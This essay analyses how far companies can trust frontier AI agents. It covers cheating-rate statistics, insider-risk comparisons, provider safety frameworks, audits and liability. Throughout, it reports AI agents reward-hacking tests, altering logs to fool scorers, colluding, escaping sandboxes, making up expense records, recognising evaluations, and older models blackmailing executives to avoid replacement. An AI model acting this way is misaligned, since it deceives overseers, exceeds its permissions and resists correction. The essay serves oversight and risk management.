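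The cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that several open-weight models were among the worst, but two closed models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, cheated even more. The argument for caring about small cheats like the deleted file is that they point to larger problems where the stakes are higher. Cawley (2026) quotes this view in his headline, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. The break-in at Hugging Face, which began as an attempt to cheat on a test, supports it.

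Suppose a company's agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day. The table shows how many tasks would involve cheating if all of them resembled Gray Swan's scenarios, and how many would if only 1% did and the rest offered no temptation to cheat.

| Model | Rate in Gray Swan's test | Cheating per day if every task resembles the test | Cheating per day if 1 task in 100 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 80 | about 1 |
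| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 410 | about 4 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 800 | 8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 5,090 | about 51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 6,280 | about 63 |

The last column is only an illustration, because nobody knows the true share. To measure cheating, researchers have to build situations in which an agent can cheat and might gain from it, but much office work isn't like that. If an invoice matches its order and the bank details are on file, the quickest way to finish the task is to do it properly. To estimate its own risk, a company would have to multiply its number of tasks by the share that offer a tempting shortcut and by the rate at which its model takes such shortcuts. Gray Swan measured only that rate, and only for its own mix of scenarios. An average of 4% could come from a small risk in all 25 scenarios, or from a model that cheats every time in one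 of them and never in the others. In the second case, a company's rate would depend almost entirely on whether its work included that one situation.

Models could also misbehave more often at work than in tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it, and Vaid's agents cheated far more once they could see that others had got away with it.

The results for Claude Opus 5.5 show how much depends on the test. It never cheated in Vaid's experiments, but it did in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs and crossed the boundary in 3.3% of Anthropic's sandbox scenarios. These figures are compatible, because a clean record over Vaid's 84 runs would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3.5% even if the runs were fully independent. The ranking of providers also depends on the test. The two Claude models the UK institute tested cheated less often than the three OpenAI models, but in Gray Swan's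 test GPT-6.2 Astra cheated less often than every Claude model. Vaid cites another study, by Hu and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

Every result here is consistent with "regardless of their origin" if the phrase means that no provider has yet made a model that a company can leave unchecked. Gray Swan's results rule out the reading that models from every provider are equally untrustworthy, since the worst model cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best. The provider's name is a rough guide because models from the same provider can differ widely. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, while Anthropic's Mythos line went from 39% to 3.1% in the sandbox test between two versions. A customer learns more from recent results for the exact model it plans to use than from the provider's name.

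Trust is therefore a matter of degree, and how much a lower error rate matters depends on the task. If an agent sorts incoming mail, the difference between 1 error a day and 63 may decide whether it is worth having. An action that could empty the company's bank account needs a safeguard even at the lowest measured error rate, so Gallot's phrase is nearly right for such actions.

### Untrustworthy, or untrustworthy without checks

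Gallot's premises support the claim that frontier models cannot be "fully trusted", which is how Riley paraphrased her argument. That claim also leads to her conclusion, because a company that checks its agents doesn't treat having chosen them as enough reason to trust them. Taken literally, "cannot be trusted" makes the stronger claim that a company should not rely on a frontier model for anything important. Nothing in the evidence supports this. In Gray Swan's test, the best model did the job without cheating in more than 99% of runs, even though the situations offered it a shortcut. Microsoft can't mean the stronger claim either, since it sells agents and uses them to guard other agents.

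The weaker claim is still demanding, because reward hacking is a way of passing checks. A check that catches 95% of cheating would miss 4 of 80 cheats a day, or 314 of 6,280, assuming the agents aren't trying to pass that check. But Vaid's cheating agents passed the visible test every time, since that was the point of the cheat, and some agents at OpenAI tried to alter the records of their own actions because they expected a scorer to read them. Wijk and colleagues found successful small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

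Vaid recommends that a system accept an agent's work only after the work has passed tests that the agent can't see. For the invoice agent, the finance department could use a program that the agent can't read or change to compare the agent's record of each day's payments with the bank statement. This would catch an unpaid invoice that the agent had marked as paid to clear its queue. It would not catch a payment to a fraudster whose details the agent had already entered as the supplier's, so a person would still have to confirm any change of bank details before the money was sent. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that some researchers think that, as models improve, better security controls alone won't prevent more incidents like the one at Hugging Face. If they are right, providers will also have to work on the models themselves.

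## How far the comparison with an employee holds

Microsoft proposes managing untrustworthy agents the way companies manage people. In his October essay, Nadella argued that AI models with access to a company's systems resemble the powerful insiders that companies already manage, so the same identity checks, limited privileges, logs and boundaries should work on them.

The argument is only as strong as the resemblance between agents and employees in whatever makes insider-risk practices work. Nadella based the comparison on one narrow point, that a sufficiently capable actor with access to important systems "can make mistakes or be compromised" even if it means no harm. This is true of both a finance clerk and an invoice agent, and it requires no view about what goes on inside either of them. In a talk transcribed in InfoCaptor's *Satya Nadella*, he said he was not "into this anthropomorphizing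 AI at all" and approached AI as a tool.

A harsher comparison had already appeared in Risk.net, a trade publication for risk managers in finance. In *Why AI agents are like staff you can't trust*, published on 22 September, Mannix (2026) argued that the uncertainty inherent in generative AI forces risk managers to be more adversarial. An adversarial approach assumes from the start that the particular member of staff may be dishonest, whereas most workplace rules assume that nearly all staff are honest and try to catch the exceptions.

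### Nadella's remarks in Sydney

Nadella repeated his advice in a conversation with Commonwealth Bank's chief executive, Matt Comyn, which was recorded on 2 November and shown on 18 November at the bank's Accelerate AI event in Sydney. "We need to treat some of these models as insider risk," he said, according to *Aussie firms cautioned on artificial intelligence* (2026), a report from the news agency AAP published in The Queenslander. He wanted companies to surround the models with "very capable layers" and to have observability at every layer, starting with the model. "Some of these models" is narrower than the essay's advice, which covered frontier models in general, but a passing phrase in a conversation is weak evidence that he had changed his mind.

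He also warned that any outside attacker can now carry out the kind of attack that used to take a nation state. The Queenslander recalled that in June an autonomous OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to Australian government systems, including health statistics. Besides security, the subjects included productivity, competitive advantage and changes to the workforce, according to CommBank's *Accelerating AI*.

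Nadella may have come closer to comparing agents with employees in Sydney than in the essay. In *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, Neely (2026) reports him saying that companies should give each agent and each model a separate identity, with permissions and a record of its actions, as they do for an employee. Neely was paraphrasing him, citing an article in Capital Brief, and the AAP report has no such remark, so the mention of an employee may not be Nadella's own.

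### Vetting and references

A company hiring a finance clerk reads a CV, phones a former employer and perhaps checks for a criminal record, but none of this shows how the applicant would handle the company's own invoices. The company can test an agent directly by giving it several thousand old invoices, some with planted errors, and counting its mistakes before it handles real payments. A clerk would need weeks to get through that many. If the agent gets 3,000 in a row right, the company can be about 95% confident that its error rate on similar invoices is below 1 in 1,000.

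The Next Web (2025) argued that an agent that only looks up information needs less testing than one that takes on a wide range of human tasks. Agents are easier to vet than people as long as the test resembles the job, but the results are much less informative about situations that nobody thought to test.

### Fear, liability and loyalty

Much of what keeps employees honest is missing from Nadella's list of practices. A clerk who diverts a payment risks dismissal and prosecution, and knows that the accounting system keeps a log. The log both deters the clerk and helps the company find out afterwards what happened. Such logs do not reliably deter agents. During the break-in at Hugging Face, some of OpenAI's agents responded to the possibility of being checked by trying to alter the record.

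Threatening to shut an agent down may not deter it either. Garicano quotes agents from the same incident that were willing to be eliminated so that the others could learn how the grading worked. One of them reasoned, "Sacrifice rational." A threat could make matters worse, since the older models in Anthropic's 2025 experiments often turned to blackmail when they learned that an executive planned to replace them. Although agents are harder to deter than people, they are much easier to dismiss, because the company doesn't have to give notice and the agent won't take the customer list to a competitor.

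The law also gives a company less help with an agent than with an employee. A company can sue a dishonest clerk or report the clerk to the police, but it can do neither to an agent. In an interview about groups of AI agents (Franklin and Rachman 2026, *Q&A*), the philosopher Christian List called part of this problem a "responsibility gap", meaning a harm that nobody can trace to a particular person's actions. Many legal systems deal with such gaps in business by holding the corporation itself liable. List pointed out that a court can take a corporation's assets, and asked what the equivalent would be for an AI system. Until there is an answer, this difference makes agents harder to manage than employees.

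The comparison is less clear-cut on loyalty. An agent has no debts or grudges, so it lacks the usual motives of a malicious insider, but it also has no attachment to the company. A clerk who gets a strange request to change a supplier's bank details might hesitate because she cares about the firm, or at least about her colleagues' jobs, whereas a stranger may be able to redirect an agent with a paragraph of hidden text. The agents at OpenAI did act as if they were loyal, but to one another. Garicano quotes one that called a step "altruistic" because it would help "my peers". Where loyalty is concerned, an agent is probably safer than a person if it never reads text from outsiders, and probably less safe if it opens the company's mail.

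### Speed

Suppose a clerk enters a payment every ten minutes and an agent enters one every ten seconds, and a fraudster tricks both into paying a false account. If the company takes an hour to notice, the clerk will have made 6 payments and the agent 360. The company needs the same control for both, but a response time that is tolerable with the clerk could be ruinous with the agent.

*AI agents behaving badly*, from the English and Welsh accountancy body ICAEW, describes a small case from December 2025. A Greek photographer asked an agent in Antigravity, Google's platform for building software with agents, to sort his files, and it reportedly deleted everything on a hard drive. He admitted he was partly to blame for trusting it so much. Someone sorting the files by hand would have had more time to notice the mistake.

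Speed makes agents harder to manage, but the company can choose how fast they work. It could cap the invoice agent at 20 payments an hour, or have it wait for a person's approval once the day's total passes a certain sum. Either limit would lose the company some of the time it had hoped to save.

### Copies and shared mistakes

Unlike an employee, an agent can be copied, so a company can run a hundred of the same one. If the agent misreads American dates, one change to its instructions can fix every copy, whereas the company would have to retrain its clerks one at a time. But until somebody finds the flaw, every copy may have it, which is especially dangerous when one copy checks another's work.

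Suppose two people review the same invoices separately, and each misses 5% of the faulty ones. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%. Out of 10,000 faulty invoices, one reviewer would miss 500, but only 25 would get past both. If two copies of one model do the reviews instead, each may still miss 5%, but a layout that confuses one copy may also confuse the other. In the worst case, both miss the same 500 invoices, and the second review catches no additional errors.

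Most real cases will lie in between. If each reviewer misses a share *p* of the errors, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*). With *p* = 5%, both miss 0.25% of the errors if they are independent (*r* = 0) and 5% if their misses are perfectly correlated (*r* = 1). A correlation of only 0.1 raises the share from 0.25% to about 0.73%, nearly three times as much, and 0.5 raises it to about 2.6%. Two people can also miss the same errors, particularly if the same manager trained them. Copies of a model can differ in what they miss, because their outputs vary from run to run. To learn the correlation for its own agents, a company would have to plant known errors and count how many got past both reviewers.

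List gave Franklin and Rachman an example of independent judgements working well together. In the 1990s, Nicholas Miller, who studies how groups reach decisions, took the multiple-choice exams of students at the University of Maryland and invented an "aggregate student" who gave the most common answer in the class to each question. The aggregate student did much better than the average real student. List attributed the result to Condorcet's jury theorem, which in its basic form says that a majority of independent voters, each more likely to be right than wrong, becomes more reliable as the group grows. Independence is essential because if a class were made up of exact copies of one student, its aggregate student would get that student's mark, however large the class was. Nadella's call for model diversity, which includes not letting a model verify its own work, is partly an answer to this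 problem.

### A stable identity

An employee remains the same person from day to day, but an agent combines a model, instructions, tools and stored information, and changing any of these can alter its behaviour while its account name stays the same. Several copies can also use one account at once, so the company cannot tell from the log which copy made a payment.

According to Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, agents at OpenAI created identity badges after impersonators began posting false messages on their board.

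This makes an agent harder to manage than a person, though much of the difficulty comes from poor record-keeping. A company can give each copy its own account and record which model version and instructions it uses. If the company runs an open-weight model on its own machines, it can also keep the version fixed. With a closed model, the company depends on the provider to say when something has changed.

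### Explaining, replaying and stopping

After a wrong payment, a manager can ask the clerk what happened. The clerk may lie or misremember, but the manager can check the answer with colleagues and ask again. An agent will also explain itself if asked, and its chain of thought may contain a fuller explanation. Nadella called access to the chain of thought "non-negotiable", but said it can't be relied on because nobody yet knows how to make a model's outputs consistently faithful. He also said that "neuralese", model reasoning in a form people can't read, is no excuse for keeping that reasoning opaque.

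An agent's finished work can be as misleading as its explanations. *What Happens When AI Stops Asking Permission* (Kleppe, Mills and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from a paper by Stanford and Carnegie Mellon researchers. An agent had to turn expense receipts into a spreadsheet but couldn't process them, so it made up plausible records, including restaurant names. A dishonest employee might do the same, but would usually have something to gain from it.

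However, a company can sometimes look inside an agent, which no employer can do with a clerk. *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026) describes a system at the bank that "reads the mind" of agents and flags those about to do something risky. The system is still at the research stage, and a company that rents a closed model usually can't see its internal workings. Most customers therefore can't check an agent's account of itself this way, and that account is no more reliable than a person's and perhaps less so.

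The company doesn't have to rely on that account, however, because it can run the agent again with no memory of the first attempt, which it can't do with an employee. Suppose the invoice agent pays the wrong supplier. If the company has saved the invoice, the instructions and the model version, it can repeat the task with the same material 100 times in a sandbox. If the agent pays the wrong supplier in 40 of those runs, something in the material is probably misleading it, and the company can remove one item at a time until the error disappears. If the agent makes the mistake only once, the failure is rare, and the company needs a check on the payment itself.

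A company can also stop an agent in the middle of a task, which Nadella compares to pulling an emergency brake. An employer can suspend a clerk only after somebody has found her and told her. These are the clearest ways in which an agent is easier to manage than a person, but they depend on how well the system is engineered. The agents at OpenAI got out of their sandboxes, and a badly timed stop can leave a payment sent but not recorded, so that the next agent sends it again.

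### When the agents form an organisation

The comparison with an employee also assumes that a company deals with one agent at a time. Garicano thinks a group of agents is better understood as an organisation. He draws on the economics of the workplace, where workers can undo a system of incentives by making deals with one another. If a company requires everybody to swipe out at the end of the day, workers can take turns leaving early while a colleague swipes their cards, so that each card shows a full day's work.

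He also cites *Management and the Worker*, a 1939 study by Roethlisberger and Dickson of men who wired telephone equipment. Management gave each man a sound incentive to work faster by paying by the piece. But the men cancelled that incentive by agreeing among themselves on a fair day's output and punishing anyone who worked much faster or slower, for instance with a punch on the arm.

Garicano therefore wants AI developers to ask whether agents could do better by making a deal with each other than by following the rules. Economists call an arrangement that leaves no such deal "collusion-proof". He concedes that this standard may be too much to ask with people, but he considers it virtually certain that AI agents, which can try thousands of paths in seconds, will find any deal that exists. That goes beyond the evidence, since some of the agents at OpenAI refused to take part and many groups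 of agents work without incident. Still, a company would be unwise to count on agents overlooking an easy deal.

Michael Morris, who researches how groups form shared norms, reaches a similar view through psychology. He distinguishes a swarm, in which each member reacts to its neighbours, from a tribe, which has shared norms, ideals and institutions. Ants and flocks of birds are swarms. Morris argues that the OpenAI agents were a tribe because they invented commands such as HOLD and VETO, gave up their own computing budgets for the group's benefit and rewrote the record of what they had done. The distinction matters for defence because a few compromised members can, he writes, lead a whole swarm astray. That would presumably be harder in a group that checks its members' badges.

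His claim that the agents were becoming conscious of themselves as a community is more doubtful, because written reasoning can't establish consciousness. Garicano avoids the problem with an argument from the economist Milton Friedman, that equations can predict an expert billiards player's shots even though the player doesn't solve them. In the same way, a company can plan for agents that behave as if they had an organisation without deciding whether they experience anything.

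List told Franklin and Rachman that a collective counts as an agent in its own right only if it represents its environment, has goals, and can act on that environment to pursue them. A crowd moving through a square doesn't qualify. By this test, the networks in Sumer Vaid's experiments, where agents copied cheating from their neighbours, look more like the crowd. The agents that attacked Hugging Face come closer to qualifying, since they shared what they knew on a message board, pursued a common aim and divided up the work.

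Checks on one agent at a time can miss what several agents do together. Suppose a finance department lets each invoice agent pay up to £10,000 without a person's approval. A bill for £90,000 is overdue, and the manager who could approve it is away. Nine agents each pay £10,000. Every agent has stayed within its limit, and every log entry looks normal. To catch this, the company has to add up the payments to each supplier across all its agents.

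Companies know that staff can collude, and one of their main defences is to divide a job between two people. That works partly because each conspirator has to worry that the other will confess. Agents with no fear of punishment have less reason to worry, so splitting a job between two of them protects the company less than splitting it between two clerks. On the other hand, a company can try to cut off communication between its agents, which it couldn't do with clerks who see each other every day. It would have to be thorough, because Morris describes how the OpenAI agents left their first messages in the names of directories.

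A company whose only agent handles invoices can set most of this aside for now, because the employee comparison fits that agent fairly well. The comparison becomes less useful as the company adds agents that share files and a goal.

### What to borrow from personnel management

The comparison is most useful for deciding who grants authority. Neely points out that a brilliant analyst doesn't get signing rights on the treasury account, because ability and authority are separate questions. Different people answer them and record the answers in a register. He says most companies that deploy AI settle both questions with a single click. A company that listed its agents in the same register as its staff would at least know what it had allowed the agents to do.

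Experience with managing employees does less to prepare a company for later pressure to widen an agent's access. Extra data can improve an agent's performance, whereas a clerk who reads the personnel files doesn't get better at processing invoices. ICAEW's *Can AI agents create regulatory compliance risks* describes the temptation to give agents unrestricted access to data, which can break data protection law. A manager who thinks of the agent as a clerk may not expect this pressure, or may see each new permission as a reasonable way to help it do its job.

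The comparison is most misleading about trust that builds up over time. TechFinitive's *You wouldn't give a graduate the keys to the office* contrasts new graduates, who may wait 18 months for any real autonomy, with agents that many companies trust from the first day. Starting an agent with narrow permissions is sensible, but the good record it builds applies to a particular model with particular instructions, rather than to a person who will still be there next year. If the provider replaces the model after the agent has handled invoices without error for 18 months, the company should repeat its tests before giving the new version the old one's permissions.

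## Why a provider's assurances are not enough

A provider normally tests a new model before releasing it and publishes some of the results. Nadella argued that the company running the invoice agent should still repeat the tests, because it remains responsible for what the model does despite the provider's assurances.

### Nadella's argument

He starts with the difficulty of tracing a model's output to its source, which limits what a provider can prove about the model. If a model pays an invoice twice, the provider can retrain and retest it, but can't identify the cause and prove that no similar fault remains. The provider's assurances therefore rest on samples of the model's behaviour.

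Nadella concludes from this, and from the access that businesses give their models, that no company can outsource responsibility for what AI does "on our behalf". In that phrase he assumes, without arguing for it, that whoever lets a model act for them must answer for the result. Most businesses already accept this about their other suppliers. If a courier loses a parcel, the shop still owes its customer the goods, however good the courier's record was.

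That conclusion doesn't depend on the steps about tracing and access, because a company also answers for what it does with software that engineers understand perfectly. Those steps explain why the responsibility is harder to meet with a model, which neither the company nor the provider can fully inspect.

### False, insufficient, or beside the point

The claim that a provider's assurances aren't enough could mean that they are false, that they are true but leave too much out, or that even sound assurances don't change who is responsible. A customer who thinks an assurance is false should change provider and perhaps call a lawyer. One who thinks it is incomplete should ask for more tests or run some. If responsibility stays with the customer, the finance department needs somebody to answer for the invoice agent even when the provider's tests were flawless.

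Nadella's sentence is about responsibility, and Constantin (2026) reads it the same way in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*. The rest of Nadella's essay also supports the view that assurances are insufficient, since he wants organisations to keep testing their whole systems and to validate a model's work independently of the model. He does not accuse any provider in the essay of making false statements.

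Some reports turned this into advice to stop blindly trusting AI developers, but the word "blindly" doesn't occur in the essay. ClawBeat's *Microsoft says AI agents are like insider threats* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch article, says that Nadella "explicitly cautioned" against blindly trusting model providers, but he did not do so explicitly. Free Press Journal's *'Trust The Model The Least'* refers to "blind trust in AI models", which is at least about models rather than their developers. Microsoft did use the word in its "double agents" post of November 2025, but about agents, not the companies that make the models. The Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for 'Emergency Brake' on Advanced AI* (2026) is closer to the essay. It paraphrases Nadella as saying that those deploying AI "should not simply rely on assurances".

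The "blindly" version is reasonable practical advice, because a company that will be held responsible for a model would be foolish to trust it without checking. But it shifts Nadella's emphasis from the customer's duty to the developer's honesty.

### What providers offer

The most familiar assurance is the system card, a document that describes a model and reports its test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers topics including dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity and safeguards. The two names refer to the same model with different safeguards, so a customer has to check which results apply to the version it is buying. In the card, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents had made the company less certain. This disclosure suggests that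 the card was not meant only to reassure customers.

A risk report uses such evidence to argue for a conclusion. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, bases its case about misalignment on eight claims, including that "expected harm from known misalignment is low". It then lists the limitations of that case, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

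Providers also publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will find, measure and limit catastrophic risks. The customer's contract with the provider is usually the only one of these documents that gives the customer a direct claim against it.

The wording of an assurance can matter a great deal. Three days after Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, it clarified that its testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system. The correction is to Anthropic's credit, but a customer who read only the first version might have thought the testing was broader than it was.

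A bigger problem for an ordinary business is that risk reports and safety frameworks deal mainly with catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Even if a provider is right that its model is very unlikely to cause one, the model could still pay the wrong supplier.

### What the safety frameworks commit providers to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% for an exemplary commitment. The overall score gives equal weight to four areas. The table shows the scores of six companies, the median of all 12, and the score a company would get if it adopted the best commitment any of them had made on each criterion.

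| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
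| Best commitments combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

Much of the weakness comes from wording that leaves the decision to the provider, such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and zero on promising to let outside evaluators report without interference. Anthropic committed to a third-party compliance review about once a year but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so an auditor could confirm that the company had followed its procedure without judging whether the procedure worked.

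These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. The scores are also a poor guide to choosing a provider. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while another assessment, AI Lab Watch, used different criteria and gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues worked, had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The frameworks date from 2025, and Anthropic replaced its own in February 2026.

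The study is more persuasive about the industry as a whole. A framework that combined the best existing commitments would score three times the median, so companies could promise much more by adopting commitments that others have already made. Until they do, a customer who reads a framework often can't tell what the provider would do in a given case, or check afterwards whether it did what it promised.

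### What a provider's own tests can miss

A provider's honest assurance can be incomplete, as Anthropic's was in 2026. On 30 July the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. The company found these in August while gathering material for the outside evaluator METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

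Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The provider's work is valuable partly because no ordinary customer could have run this search. But the July statement had been incomplete for weeks, and the prospect of an outsider reading the transcripts led to the correction.

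Providers also have limited time to test a model. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review of Claude Mythos Preview before letting it act as an agent more widely inside the company. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The institute concluded that testing before release is necessary but can't be the main form of control.

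Models increasingly recognise tests, too. The UK's AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). This doesn't establish that the model behaved better as a result. Anthropic's own audit came closer to answering that question. It found that in 43% of transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

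The missing estimate could matter a lot. As an invented example, suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 5% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, the measured rate will be 0.96 × 0.1% + 0.04 × 5%, or about 0.3%. If it never suspects a test at work, it will misbehave in 5% of runs there, about 17 times the measured rate. But if suspicion doesn't affect a model's behavior, the measured rate is accurate. A customer who reads only the measured rate can't tell which case applies.

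### Outside checks

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework". A provider has to decide whether its model is safe enough while trying to release it ahead of competitors. It can also influence the timing, scope and publication of any outside assessment that uses confidential information. Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors get secure access to this information, including model internals and interviews with staff, and then publish conclusions that others can rely on.

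Their proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best of current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. The second uses more confidential information and covers the whole company. At the highest, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't yet feasible. By this standard, even the best assurance a customer can get today depends partly on trusting what the provider says.

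Several of the contributors work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI and would gain from more auditing. Their examples are still good evidence that outside testing helps, since government institutes in Britain and the United States have found safety problems that developers fixed before release. The proposal would also leave gaps, because it focuses on closed models while Nadella's warning also covers open-weight ones, and because an audit can become misleading within days or weeks if the system changes.

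Outside testing also remains largely voluntary. Anthropic reportedly didn't give the UK institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, the first time it had left the institute out of such tests (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The institute did test the next version. Access to a provider's internal systems can be just as useful. METR reported in October 2026 that outside testers had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents.

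A regulator can demand evidence whether or not the provider agrees. In mid-October, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

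The FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices, so its inquiry could show whether any provider's public assurances were false. But a subpoena is only a request for evidence. For now, the evidence that assurances are incomplete, much of which comes from the providers' own disclosures, is far stronger than the evidence that they are dishonest.

### Can a customer do any better?

A company's own tests of a model would be worse than the provider's, so advising it not to rely on the provider's may seem odd. A customer that rents a closed model can't examine the weights and seldom employs anyone who would know how. It also has too little data to find rare failures. To be about 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 invoices, a company would need to process roughly 300,000 invoices in a row without that failure. At 2,000 invoices a month, that would take more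 than 12 years.

This objection is right about general safety testing. Thousands of customers would waste effort by repeating the same tests on the same model. Brundage and colleagues give this as a reason for shared audits, which would help most where a company has little expertise of its own. But a customer has to decide what its own agent may do, not how safe the model is in general. It knows things the provider doesn't, such as which suppliers have recently changed banks and how large a payment would hurt the company. It can also set a payment limit without knowing anything about the model. So a company can meet much of its responsibility without matching the provider's skill.

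Some faults would get past both payment limits and a customer's tests. Suppose a new version of a model starts to treat a particular invoice layout as already approved, and each payment is too small to attract attention. The provider could see the pattern across many customers long before any one of them did. The customer depends on the provider to look for such faults and report what it finds.

### Who pays when something goes wrong

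"Responsibility" can mean either a duty to take care or liability, the legal obligation to pay for harm. Nadella didn't mention liability. The Business Index's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella Tells Businesses to Treat AI as an Insider Threat* (2026) nevertheless took him to mean that "the cost and liability now sit with buyers". An essay can't move liability from one company to another. A customer's responsibility also doesn't cancel the provider's, and a court may find both at fault.

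Still, there is good reason to worry that the argument will shift responsibility from providers to customers. Suppose a flaw in a model costs each of 10,000 customers £500 a year, or £5 million in all. The provider could remove it once for £1 million, or each customer could guard against it for £200, or £2 million in all. It is cheapest for the provider to fix the flaw, but it has less reason to do so if the customers bear all the losses. A provider might also cite Microsoft's warning in court, arguing that the customer knew models couldn't be trusted and went ahead anyway.

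If providers instead had to pay for every failure, a finance department would have little reason to stop giving its agent full use of a manager's account. The customer can easily correct that mistake, while the provider may not even know about it. A sensible rule would make each side pay for the failures it could have prevented more easily than the other.

Contracts often don't follow that rule. Software vendors commonly cap what they will pay, for instance at the fees the customer paid over the past year. Suppose the invoice agent sends £400,000 to a fraudster, and the contract caps the provider's liability at £60,000. Even if the model was entirely at fault, the company would lose at least £340,000 unless it recovered the money or had insurance. The contract also binds only the two companies that signed it, so an unpaid supplier can still pursue the company for the money it is owed, whatever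 the company agreed with its model provider.

Brundage and colleagues describe the standard of care for companies that deploy frontier AI as unsettled, so a court could later find a company negligent for a decision that seemed reasonable at the time. An independent audit would help the company show that it had taken care. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large provider violates its own safety framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Many of the frameworks are vague, so a violation might be hard to prove, and a fine wouldn't compensate the customer.

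Three major proposals in the US Congress could change this, but none was law as of 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. That approval would assure customers more than a provider's word, but Nadella's argument would still apply, because a regulator that approves a model hasn't approved every use a company might make of it.

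The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, addresses liability most directly by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If a customer's agent broke into another company's systems unprompted, the victim could presumably hold the developer liable. The draft might do less for a company whose agent pays the wrong supplier, because that company is the developer's customer and bears most of the loss itself. Even if the draft passed, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

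### Microsoft as a provider

Microsoft increasingly makes the models inside its own products, so Nadella's argument applies to those models too. The Deep View reported in July 2026 that Microsoft was replacing OpenAI and Anthropic models with its own, in an item about AI features in programs such as Excel and Outlook. Customers who use those features rely on Microsoft's assurances about both the model and the software around it. Microsoft's safety framework scored 18%, the median. It did comparatively well on internal audit and naming the executives who own each risk, but it shared the lowest score for identifying risks.

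A provider can foresee a danger, build safeguards and still fail to prevent it, as Microsoft did with its AI assistant, Copilot. In 2025 the security company Aim found a flaw in Copilot called EchoLeak, a type of flaw that lets an attacker trick a model into exposing data beyond its permissions. Aim's Gruss told Fortune (2025) that Microsoft had tried to block such attacks at several points but failed because "AI is so unpredictable and the attack surface is so big". One flaw from 2025 doesn't establish how safe Copilot is now, but it does show that Microsoft's customers had the same reason as other providers' customers to limit what their assistant could reach.

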